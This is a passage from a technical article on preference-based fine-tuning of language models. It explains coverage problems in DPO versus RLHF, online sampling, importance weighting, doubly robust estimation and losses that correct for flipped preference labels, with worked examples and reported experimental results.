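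Nothing bounds the error on responses that the data omit. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, judges compare only A with B and prefer A by 4 to 1, and $\beta = 1$. A policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities of 72%, 18% and 10% fits these votes perfectly, but so does one with probabilities of 8%, 2% and 90%. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that, in general, multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the other responses in any way leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

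### Why online reinforcement learning needs less coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used this weakness to prove a separation between DPO and two-stage RLHF. In their analysis, both methods learn from the same fixed set of labels, which follow the Bradley–Terry model, but RLHF also samples responses from the current policy during training.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose training makes the implicit reward of each of those two too low by a small amount $\delta$ (with the true rewards shifted so that $Z(x) = 1$). The policy's probabilities for the two responses add up to $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ instead of 1, and the third response gets the remainder. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the remainder is 63%. Since the reference policy never produces the third response,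 the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, even though the reward error on the data is small.

To rule this out, DPO needs global coverage, meaning $C$ must be finite for every policy, not just the best one. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is also sufficient. The trained policy then falls short of the optimum by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error under the reference policy.

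RLHF gets by with less because its policy cannot move arbitrarily far. Suppose the reward model's outputs always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The optimised policy scores at least as well on the second-stage objective as the reference policy, whose own KL penalty is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

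The guarantee for RLHF therefore requires the data to cover only policies within this distance of the reference. RLHF computes the KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so the penalty increases as soon as the policy drifts towards responses outside the data. The DPO loss constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset.

The argument relies heavily on rewards being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would fail on the same three responses, but reply that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Even with bounded rewards, the permitted distance from the reference can be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as the reference does. The infinite divergence is also an idealisation, because a language model gives every sequence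 of tokens some probability. The theorems establish a difference in the worst case, and experiments are needed to show how much it matters for a real model.

Song and colleagues tested the mechanism with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds what DPO lacks, a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own samples. These samples need no labels. When GPT-4 evaluated summaries of forum posts, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and its KL divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49. The win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both comparisons average three training runs. PPO still had a higher win rate on this task.

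### Extrapolating beyond the data

Offline DPO works even though no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of possible answers, which the theory alone would not predict. It works because responses share the network's parameters, so training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features, where the second response lies halfway between the first and the third. Suppose that the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, that judges compare only the first two and prefer the second by 4 to 1, that $\beta = 1$, and that rewards must be linear in the features. The fitted reward then rises as much from the second response to the third as from the first to the second, and the probabilities become 5%, 19% and 76%.

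Both of the compared responses have lost probability to a third response that nobody judged. This is correct if the third is better than the second by the same margin as the second is better than the first, but badly wrong if the trend reverses. The trend may reverse if, for example, more detail improves an answer only up to a point.

Kim, Bai and colleagues observed the same linkage in a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as expected, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. A fall in the chosen response's probability is hard to interpret because the lost probability may have gone to better or worse responses.

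### Sampling pairs from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to collect labels on responses from the current policy. Offline data are response pairs fixed before training, while online data are pairs sampled from the policy during training. Online or iterated DPO alternates between labelling a batch of online pairs and updating the policy on that batch.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this needs fewer labels. A first batch moves the policy somewhat closer to the target. The next batch then contains more of the responses that the target policy favours, so its labels are more informative, and the effect compounds. The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. To reach an error of $\epsilon$ in the policy's parameters, offline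 learning from the initial policy's samples needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ is now a feature-based version of the coverage ratio. Online DPO needs on the order of $\max(R^2/\epsilon^2,\ C\ln(R/\epsilon))$ labels, where $R$ bounds the distance between the initial and target parameters. Ignoring constant factors, $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give 100,000 labels offline and about 4,000 online.

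When the initial policy has poor coverage, online sampling still needs about $C$ labels in each batch. If that policy gives a good answer once in a million attempts, a few thousand samples will probably not include one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise describes online preference optimisation as limited by what the model itself produces, and as reshaping existing behaviour more than adding to it.

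Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose avoiding this by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed design. The design is a distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to keep the largest prediction error across all of them small. In their linear setting, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on coverage. But the design requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

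Developers who run several rounds of optimisation must choose a reference policy for each later round. In the earlier example, 80% of judges prefer A, and the first round leads to an 80/20 policy. If developers keep the original reference, later rounds lead to 80/20 again. If each round resets the reference to the previous policy, the same vote is counted again each time, and the policy moves to 94/6 and then to 98.5/1.5. Kim, Yun and colleagues regard this collapse as a flaw because the policy no longer represents the preference distribution. The algorithm that Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse resets the reference, and they present convergence to the single best response as a success. The reset suits a developer who wants only the highest-reward answer, but it introduces bias for one who wants to preserve the vote share.

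New responses also need new labels in every round, and people are slow to provide them, so an AI judge or a reward model often provides them instead. The policy then converges to the preferences of that judge or reward model, however good the coverage is.

### Evidence on online and offline pairs

Kim, Yun and colleagues report that online DPO outperformed offline DPO in their experiments and kept improving from round to round. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training on the current policy's own samples was not always effective, and that pairs from a more distant distribution sometimes gave better results. It concludes that the diversity and quality of the responses also matter, and that the mismatch between data and policy is perhaps not the main factor in preference training. Online-only training also had drawbacks in the larger Apertus model, where it produced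 brittle answers.

Selecting better responses is a separate decision from sampling responses online. In a simplified model with a Gaussian policy, Kim, Bai and colleagues compared ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$ samples. Best-of-$K$ pairs give a stronger training signal when the policy is far from its target. Near the target, each carries at most about three quarters as much information as an ordinary pair, by the paper's measure.

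Their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started from the standard UltraFeedback dataset. One run replaced each chosen response with the best of several samples from the initial model, as scored by a reward model. A second run repeated the replacement with samples from the newly trained model and continued training that model. The first run's policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, the second beat the first in 52.1%, and the second beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%. These gains are modest, and the experiment did not separate the effects of better coverage, better chosen responses and additional training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that in several cases DPO did better with randomly selected pairs of the initial model's samples than with pairs selected for the best response.

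Many developers compromise by sampling from their own model once, before training. For research agents that work through many steps, *OffSeeker* (2026) sampled several attempts at each task from the fine-tuned model and kept about 21,000 pairs in which one attempt scored strictly higher. This avoids the cost of online reinforcement learning, but the pairs match the policy less closely as training changes it. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) instead mixes fixed pairs with new samples and trains a second network to set each pair's weight.

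### Rejection sampling towards the target policy

Another approach tries to sample from the policy that training is supposed to reach. In 2024, Tianqi Liu and colleagues applied statistical rejection sampling, a much older technique, to preference optimisation. The general procedure starts with an estimated reward $\hat r$. It draws a candidate from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

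$$\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \hat r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response. The accepted candidates have a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the optimal policy for $\hat r$. In the 80/20 example with $\beta = 1$, the procedure accepts every A and a quarter of the Bs, so 80% of the accepted responses are A.

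The procedure keeps 62.5% of candidates in this case. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would accept about one B in a million. If the only high-reward response came up once in a thousand draws, almost all of the sampling would be wasted. The method also needs a reward estimate before it can choose the pairs meant to improve that estimate. Human labels on the accepted pairs can correct errors in $\hat r$ on those pairs, but not on good responses that the procedure discarded because $\hat r$ scored them too low.

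### Importance weighting

A developer with a fixed dataset and no budget for new labels can change how much each pair counts. For any quantity $f$ that depends on a pair,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[f(y_1,y_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\mu(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\mu(y_2 \mid x)}\,f(y_1,y_2)\right].$$

Weighting each pair by the product of its two ratios therefore turns an average over the dataset into an average over pairs sampled from the current policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies these weights to the DPO loss.

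Their reason concerns the KL penalty. Near the start of training, when $\beta m_\theta$ is small,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,m_\theta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,m_\theta^2.$$

The linear term pushes the policy towards the chosen response, and the squared term holds it back. If the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts as a KL penalty. This is no longer true once the policy has moved away from a fixed dataset. The squared term then also lowers the probability of both responses in the pair, which raises the total probability of responses that nobody labelled.

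In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradient of the unweighted penalty pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient when $\beta$ was large, but sometimes in the opposite direction when $\beta$ was small. The gradient of the weighted penalty stayed close to the true one whether $\beta$ was large or small. They also report that weighting reduces over-optimisation (the decline in performance as training continues) in language models, especially when $\beta$ is small.

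Reweighting the pairs increases the variance of the estimate. If both responses in a pair are ten times likelier under the policy than in the data, the pair gets a weight of 100. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pairs have this weight and the others have a weight close to zero. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the estimate is about as noisy as one from 10 labels. Large weights are common for long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 1% likelier makes the whole response 7.3 times likelier, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 53.

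Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to lower the variance, but this reintroduces some bias towards the dataset. Weighting also cannot help with responses missing from the data, and their proof that weighting is unbiased requires the two policies to produce the same set of responses. If the model can represent the true preferences exactly, unweighted maximum likelihood is already consistent for the pairs in the data. The weights matter more when the model is too simple, because the fit then depends on how often each pair appears.

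The weights also require $\mu$, which can be hard to obtain in practice. A developer who sampled the responses can calculate it, but for a public dataset generated by two dozen models it has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate biases every weight.

### A doubly robust estimator

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, combine weighting with a model of the preferences, so that an error in one need not bias the result. The approach comes from statistical work on missing data and on the effects of treatments. Their target is the probability that a judge prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from the sampling policy,

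$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[g(y,y')\big],$$

where $g(y,y')$ is the true probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and the prompt is left implicit. Nothing here assumes the Bradley–Terry model. This is a vote-share target, the average Borda count of the policy's responses against opponents drawn from $\mu$, so it keeps the Borda count's dependence on which opponents are in the data.

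Each record has two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, drawn independently from $\mu$, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if the judge preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat g$ be an estimate of $g$, and let $\hat w(y) = \pi(y)/\hat\mu(y)$ be the weight calculated from an estimated sampling policy. The doubly robust estimator averages the following quantity over the dataset:

$$\psi = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_1) + \hat g(y,Y_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\hat w(Y_1) - \hat w(Y_2)\big]\big[Z - \hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big].$$

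The first term is the preference model's estimate. The second is a weighted residual, which corrects that estimate using the difference between the actual labels and the model's predictions.

Suppose first that $\hat g = g$. Then, for any given pair, $Z$ has mean $\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)$, so the residual has mean zero whatever the weights are. The first term has mean $p(\pi)$ because $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are draws from $\mu$.

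Now suppose instead that $\hat\mu = \mu$ and that $\hat g$ may be wrong, but that $\hat g(y,y') + \hat g(y',y) = 1$, as for any sensible preference model. Weighting by $\hat w(Y_1)$ turns $Y_1$ into a draw from $\pi$, so that half of the correction averages $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}[g(y,y') - \hat g(y,y')]$. In the half with $\hat w(Y_2)$, swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $g - \hat g$, which cancels the minus sign in front and gives the same amount again. The expected value of $\psi$ is therefore

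$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\hat g(y,y')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[g(y,y') - \hat g(y,y')\big] = p(\pi).$$

In both cases, provided the weights are bounded, the average over a growing dataset converges to $p(\pi)$.

The 80/20 example shows the size of the correction. Suppose the data contain A and B equally often and the policy always answers A. Its answer is compared with another A half the time, which counts as a tie, and with B half the time, so $p(\pi) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. A useless preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives a first term of 0.5. With the right weights, 2 for A and 0 for B, the residual adds 0.15, which gives exactly 0.65. If the developer also wrongly believes that A makes up 80% of the data, the weight for A falls to 1.25 and the estimate to 0.594, which is biased but closer to 0.65 than the uncorrected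 0.5.

In general, the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat g$, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller. Xu and colleagues derive similar bounds for policies trained to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty, which they call doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). When Bradley–Terry holds, their bound for PPO contains the reward model's error by itself, the bound for DPO contains the reference policy's error by itself, and the bound for DRPO contains only the product of the two.

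One test of the estimator used film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. The true $p(\pi)$ was 0.681 for a 125-million-parameter model. The test used random numbers as the wrong preference model's predictions and the model from before fine-tuning as the wrong sampling policy. Over 500 simulations, the estimator barely improved beyond 800 records when both were wrong. Correcting either one reduced the error substantially, and with both correct the error was close to zero at 1,500 records.

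The evidence on trained policies is less clear, because nobody knows the true preferences. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, DRPO clearly beat both DPO and PPO on forum summaries, where the available reference policy came from a different dataset and was probably wrong. On Anthropic's HH dataset, DRPO with a flexible preference model performed best. The version with a Bradley–Terry model did about as well as DPO and won 57% of comparisons with PPO. Xu and colleagues did not test substantially larger models. They also cap the weights in training, so the exact guarantee does not carry over. Double robustness offers no protection where the policy gives responses that the data lack, because the estimate there depends entirely on the preference model.

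### Reducing variance without changing the target

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea inside the DPO loss. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary preference model, usually a more flexible one. For each record, it then takes the ordinary loss, subtracts the loss the auxiliary model predicts for that pair, and adds back the average predicted loss over fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy generated the data, the subtracted and added terms cancel on average.

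VRPO removes the noise from which pairs happened to enter the dataset, but not the noise in the labels. The gain disappears in large samples if the main model is correctly specified, because the expected gradient at the solution is zero for every pair, so the choice of pairs adds no noise. If the main model is misspecified, VRPO reduces the variance but not the bias, because it reaches the same wrong answer as DPO.

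Ye and colleagues report that, on the HH dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini rated VRPO's responses better than DPO's 77–81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. They used hinge loss for VRPO on this dataset because the usual loss made training unstable. The change of loss doesn't explain the result, since DPO with hinge loss won only 40–46% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. They attribute VRPO's modest improvement on forum summaries to a reference policy that did not match the data.

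Lower variance alone seems unlikely to explain a win rate near 80%. VRPO also benefits from a second, more flexible preference model and from fresh samples, and the comparison with DPO does not separate their effects. In a test with simulated film-review preferences, VRPO beat DPO even when its auxiliary model was just DPO's own estimated reward, where the theory predicts no difference. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly in this test, in which case at least part of the gain was due to optimisation.

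## Correcting for randomly wrong labels

Even a dataset with good coverage can record the wrong winner. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust training, attributes the errors in large preference datasets to annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or hostile annotators. Errors that favour one kind of response, such as longer answers, need other remedies, but errors that affect both responses equally are easier to handle because a single number describes them.

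### The flip model

The flip rate $\eta$ is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the judgement it should record. If a share $p^*$ of judges prefers A, and errors are equally likely whichever response a judge prefers, the recorded share is

$$p = (1-\eta)\,p^* + \eta\,(1-p^*).$$

Suppose $p^* = 0.70$ and $\eta = 0.20$. Of 100 judges, 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. The data contain 56 correct votes for A from the first group and 6 incorrect ones from the second, so A's recorded share is 62%. Plain DPO therefore converges to log-odds of $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$ instead of $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$, however many labels the developer collects.

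Flip rates below one half never change which response has the majority, but they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so lowering $\beta$ can't repair the damage. With 20% flips, a true share of 55% loses 40% of its log-odds and a true share of 99% loses 71%. Because of this uneven shrinkage, the recorded preferences also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If judges prefer A to B and B to C by 4 to 1, and A to C by 16 to 1, the recorded log-odds are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18, and no set of rewards fits all three.

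If $\eta$ is known, solving the equation for $p^*$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{p-\eta}{1-2\eta},$$

and $(0.62 - 0.20)/0.60$ is 0.70 again. But most pairs have only one label, so there is no recorded share to put into the formula, and the correction has to go into the loss. Below, $\Delta = \beta m_\theta$ is the difference in implicit reward between the response recorded as chosen and the one recorded as rejected.

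### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges each label by mixing in a little of the opposite one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\eta)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \eta\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With $\eta = 0.20$, each recorded vote for A counts as 0.8 of a vote for A and 0.2 of a vote for B. The total weight on A is $0.62 \times 0.8 + 0.38 \times 0.2 = 0.572$, so the policy's preference for A converges to about 57%. This is further from the true 70% than plain DPO's 62%, because smoothing applies the flips a second time instead of undoing them. Smoothing still guards against overfitting, because it keeps the log-odds finite on a pair with only one label.

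### Reweighting the loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead of adding it. Their loss, rDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\eta}.$$

To see why this works, take a judge who prefers A, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the DPO losses for a label favouring A and one favouring B. The record is right with probability $1-\eta$ and wrong with probability $\eta$, so the average rDPO loss is

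$$\frac{(1-\eta)\big[(1-\eta)\ell_A - \eta\,\ell_B\big] + \eta\big[(1-\eta)\ell_B - \eta\,\ell_A\big]}{1-2\eta} = \ell_A.$$

The $\ell_B$ terms cancel, and $(1-\eta)^2 - \eta^2$ equals $1-2\eta$, so on average the loss is what DPO would have computed from the correct label. In the example, the weight on A is $(0.62 \times 0.8 - 0.38 \times 0.2)/0.6 = 0.70$, so rDPO recovers the true share.

The correction is right on average, but it can fail when a pair has only one label. With $\eta = 0.20$, one vote for A contributes $1.33\,\ell_A - 0.33\,\ell_B$. As the policy becomes surer of A, $\ell_A$ goes to zero while $\ell_B$ grows without limit, so the loss falls towards minus infinity. Plain DPO also pushes the policy towards certainty on a single label, but its gradient shrinks towards zero as the policy gets surer. The rDPO gradient does not, because its weight on each pair exceeds DPO's by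 $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, which is one third at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. The same failure can occur with ten labels. If nine of them favour A, the corrected share at 20% flips is 117%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming bounded parameters.

The correction also requires more data. The error bound for rDPO grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)$, so rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are. The theory assumes that the developer knows $\eta$. In practice, the rDPO paper suggests tuning it by cross-validation.

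### Putting the flips inside the likelihood

A third approach leaves the labels alone and changes what the model predicts. If the policy implies that a judge prefers the chosen response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, the flip model implies that the dataset will record that choice with probability $(1-\eta)\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, minimise the negative logarithm of this probability. After dropping a constant, their loss (UDPO) is

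$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Maximum likelihood fits the rewards so that the predicted share of recorded labels favouring a response matches the actual share. In the example, this gives $0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(d) = 0.62$, where $d$ is the estimated reward of A minus that of B, so $\sigma(d) = 0.70$.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down this likelihood and set it aside as biased, because its average over flips is not the DPO loss on clean labels. The rDPO loss is unbiased in this sense at every setting of the policy. UDPO is not, but its minimum is in the right place, so the bias doesn't matter for the estimate.

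UDPO behaves better on single labels. At $\eta = 0.20$ its loss always lies between 0 and 1.39. Its gradient becomes small when the policy strongly contradicts a label, whereas DPO's gradient is largest there. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore does little harm, but a correct label also does little to fix a policy that is confidently wrong. Gradients also become small when $a$ is large, so Wang and colleagues propose a rescaled version, α-UDPO, whose largest gradient is always 1.

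### Overstating the flip rate

Nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that UDPO works without it because any assumed rate at or above the true one leads to the same solution. They recommend α-UDPO with $a = 0.8$, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%.

Their proof assumes that the true preference is certain, $p^* = 1$. Every vote for B is then an error, and exaggerating the flip rate only pushes the policy towards the correct answer. When judges really disagree, exaggerating the rate makes the policy too certain. For an assumed rate $\hat\eta$, UDPO converges to $(p-\hat\eta)/(1-2\hat\eta)$ or, once that exceeds 1, to certainty. The table shows the estimated share preferring A when the true share is 70% and the true flip rate is 20%, which makes the recorded share 62%.

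| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| 44% | 51% | no minimum | 100% |

Assuming a flip rate of 30% turns a 70/30 split into 80/20, and assuming 38% or more reduces the minority share to zero. At the recommended setting, UDPO treats every recorded majority above 56% as unanimous, even in a dataset with no errors. The claim held in a small simulation that Wang and colleagues ran with a single pair, but the true preference in that simulation was also certain. They extend the claim to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, where a developer would assume a rate as high as the worst pair's. This extension also assumes that true preferences are certain.

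Overstating $\eta$ biases the estimated vote shares, and the bias grows with the overstatement. This is harmless if a developer only wants the policy to give the majority's answer, because it never changes which answer has the majority.

### Trusting the policy over the label

Some methods avoid naming a flip rate and treat a label as suspect when the policy disagrees with it. Dr.DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, minimises

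$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

In the gradient, each label gets an extra weight proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)^{1/\beta'}$. At the default $\beta' = 1$, a label with 90% probability under the policy gets nine times the extra weight of one with 10%. Dr.DPO therefore emphasises the examples the model fits well, although Wu and colleagues derive its loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares for the worst case by emphasising examples the model fits badly.

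In the 62% example with $\beta' = 1$, the quantity to maximise is $0.62\,\sigma(d) + 0.38\,(1-\sigma(d))$, which is linear in $\sigma(d)$ and therefore largest when A is preferred with certainty. For $\beta'$ above 1, the method multiplies the recorded log-odds by $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$, so $\beta' = 2$ gives 73%. Recovering the true share of 70% would take $\beta' \approx 2.4$, while a pair with a true share of 90% would need about 1.9, so no single $\beta'$ undoes the flips on every pair.

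*ROPO* (2024) goes further by alternating between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out the pairs with the highest loss. It then uses rejection sampling to make up for the discarded information. Filtering risks removing correct labels and keeping wrong ones. In the example, 24 of the 38 recorded votes for B are genuine and 14 are flips. A filter that removed all 38 would discard more genuine votes than errors and still leave 6 wrong labels among the votes for A.

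*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility that a pair has no real winner. It compares each pair's $\Delta$ with a running average. A high value counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low value that it is flipped, and a value near the average that the pair is a tie. The loss reinforces the label, reverses it, or discourages any large difference between the two responses, each in proportion to the evidence for that case. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the early values of $\Delta$ carry little information. A tie category makes sense for pairs of equally good answers. But a low $\Delta$ shows only that the policy and the label disagree, which would also happen if the label were a genuine minority vote.

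### Errors or disagreement

Suppose 80% of the labels on a pair favour A. The judges may be unanimous, with a flip rate $\eta$ of 20%. They may be divided 80 to 20, with no errors. Or 90% of them may prefer A, with a flip rate of 12.5%. All three cases produce the same distribution of binary labels, so $\eta$ cannot be identified from the votes on the pair, whatever the loss function. A developer who picks a flip rate is therefore deciding how much of the disagreement to treat as error.

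Published noise rates don't settle this. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects the figures behind the common statement that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. It cites Zheng and colleagues (2023) for rates of 19–37% for human labels and 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. Lee and colleagues (2024) report 22% for AI judges on forum summaries and about 28–30% on Anthropic's HH dataset. Noise rates for reward models range from about 21% to 37% across several datasets.

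Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of experts. If a population is split 70 to 30 and every preference is recorded correctly, 30% of labels still disagree with an expert who shares the majority's view, and two randomly chosen judges disagree 42% of the time. The published rates could therefore arise without any mislabelled pairs. For one of their three kinds of simulated noise, Gao and colleagues draw labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which is the variation that DPO is designed to fit. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model mislabelling and uncertainty separately.

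The simulations still indicate how much noise DPO can tolerate. On a 770-million-parameter model, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point in more than half of comparisons, as one would expect if most labels are still correct.

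*RLTHF* (2025) gives a different kind of estimate. It reversed every human label that a trained model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in HH and 20% of those in the forum summaries. DPO's win rates against the fine-tuned model were 51.0% and 59.4% with the original labels, and higher with the reversed ones. This is evidence that the reversed labels produce better-rated answers, but weaker evidence that the original labels were mistakes, because reversing genuine minority votes also gives the policy a clearer signal.

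### What repeated labels and rechecks add

Repeated labels from the same annotator help to separate lasting disagreement from random choice, and they also give information about how often labels are flipped. If every annotator has a firm view and each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$, an annotator asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. This probability is 32% if the population is unanimous and 20% of labels are flipped, and zero if the population is firmly divided and no labels are flipped.

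This gives only an upper limit on the flip rate, because somebody with a mild preference who chooses A in 80% of draws also contradicts herself 32% of the time without making any recording error. Such inconsistency is common in existing data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs, and the median annotator in PluriHarms on about a third. Because the prompts were not identical, some of the conflicts may reflect real differences between them.

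Rechecking labels can identify recording errors directly. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate its noise rate. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, that is 1,000 labels. If 200 of them are wrong, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This uncertainty adds only about 0.8 points of error to the corrected share in the 70/30 example.

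The result depends on what the experts are asked. If they are asked only to pick the better response, and they side with the majority, they will reject all 38 votes for B. The estimated flip rate is then 38%, and the correction turns the recorded 62% into 100%. For any pair, experts who agree with the majority make the estimated flip rate equal to the minority's share, so the corrected vote is unanimous. Measuring flips requires finding out what the original annotators meant, for example by showing them their own labels and asking them to confirm or withdraw them.

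Rechecks should also allow ties. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, re-evaluated pairs from HH without seeing the original labels. They could declare a tie because many responses in HH are of similar quality. Without ties, a recheck would count some arbitrary choices between equally good answers as errors.

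### Results with added flips

Most experiments reverse a known fraction of labels and measure how well the trained model does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did this for film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs in which one review clearly scored higher, so the true preference was certain, and then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Smoothing (cDPO) did worse than no correction (DPO), as in the worked example.

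Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH. With 40% of the labels reversed, DPO ordered 55.2% of test pairs correctly, rDPO 57.1% and Dr.DPO 58.8%. GPT-4 preferred Dr.DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% with no labels reversed. Reversing labels should not improve a policy, so these win rates need some caution.

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on the helpfulness part of HH and on forum summaries, with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. They tuned every method separately at each flip level. They used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model on 1,000 test prompts per dataset. The table gives the average win rate, in per cent, over the six combinations of dataset and flip level.

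| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| cDPO | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| IPO (a squared loss) | 81.8 | 72.0 |
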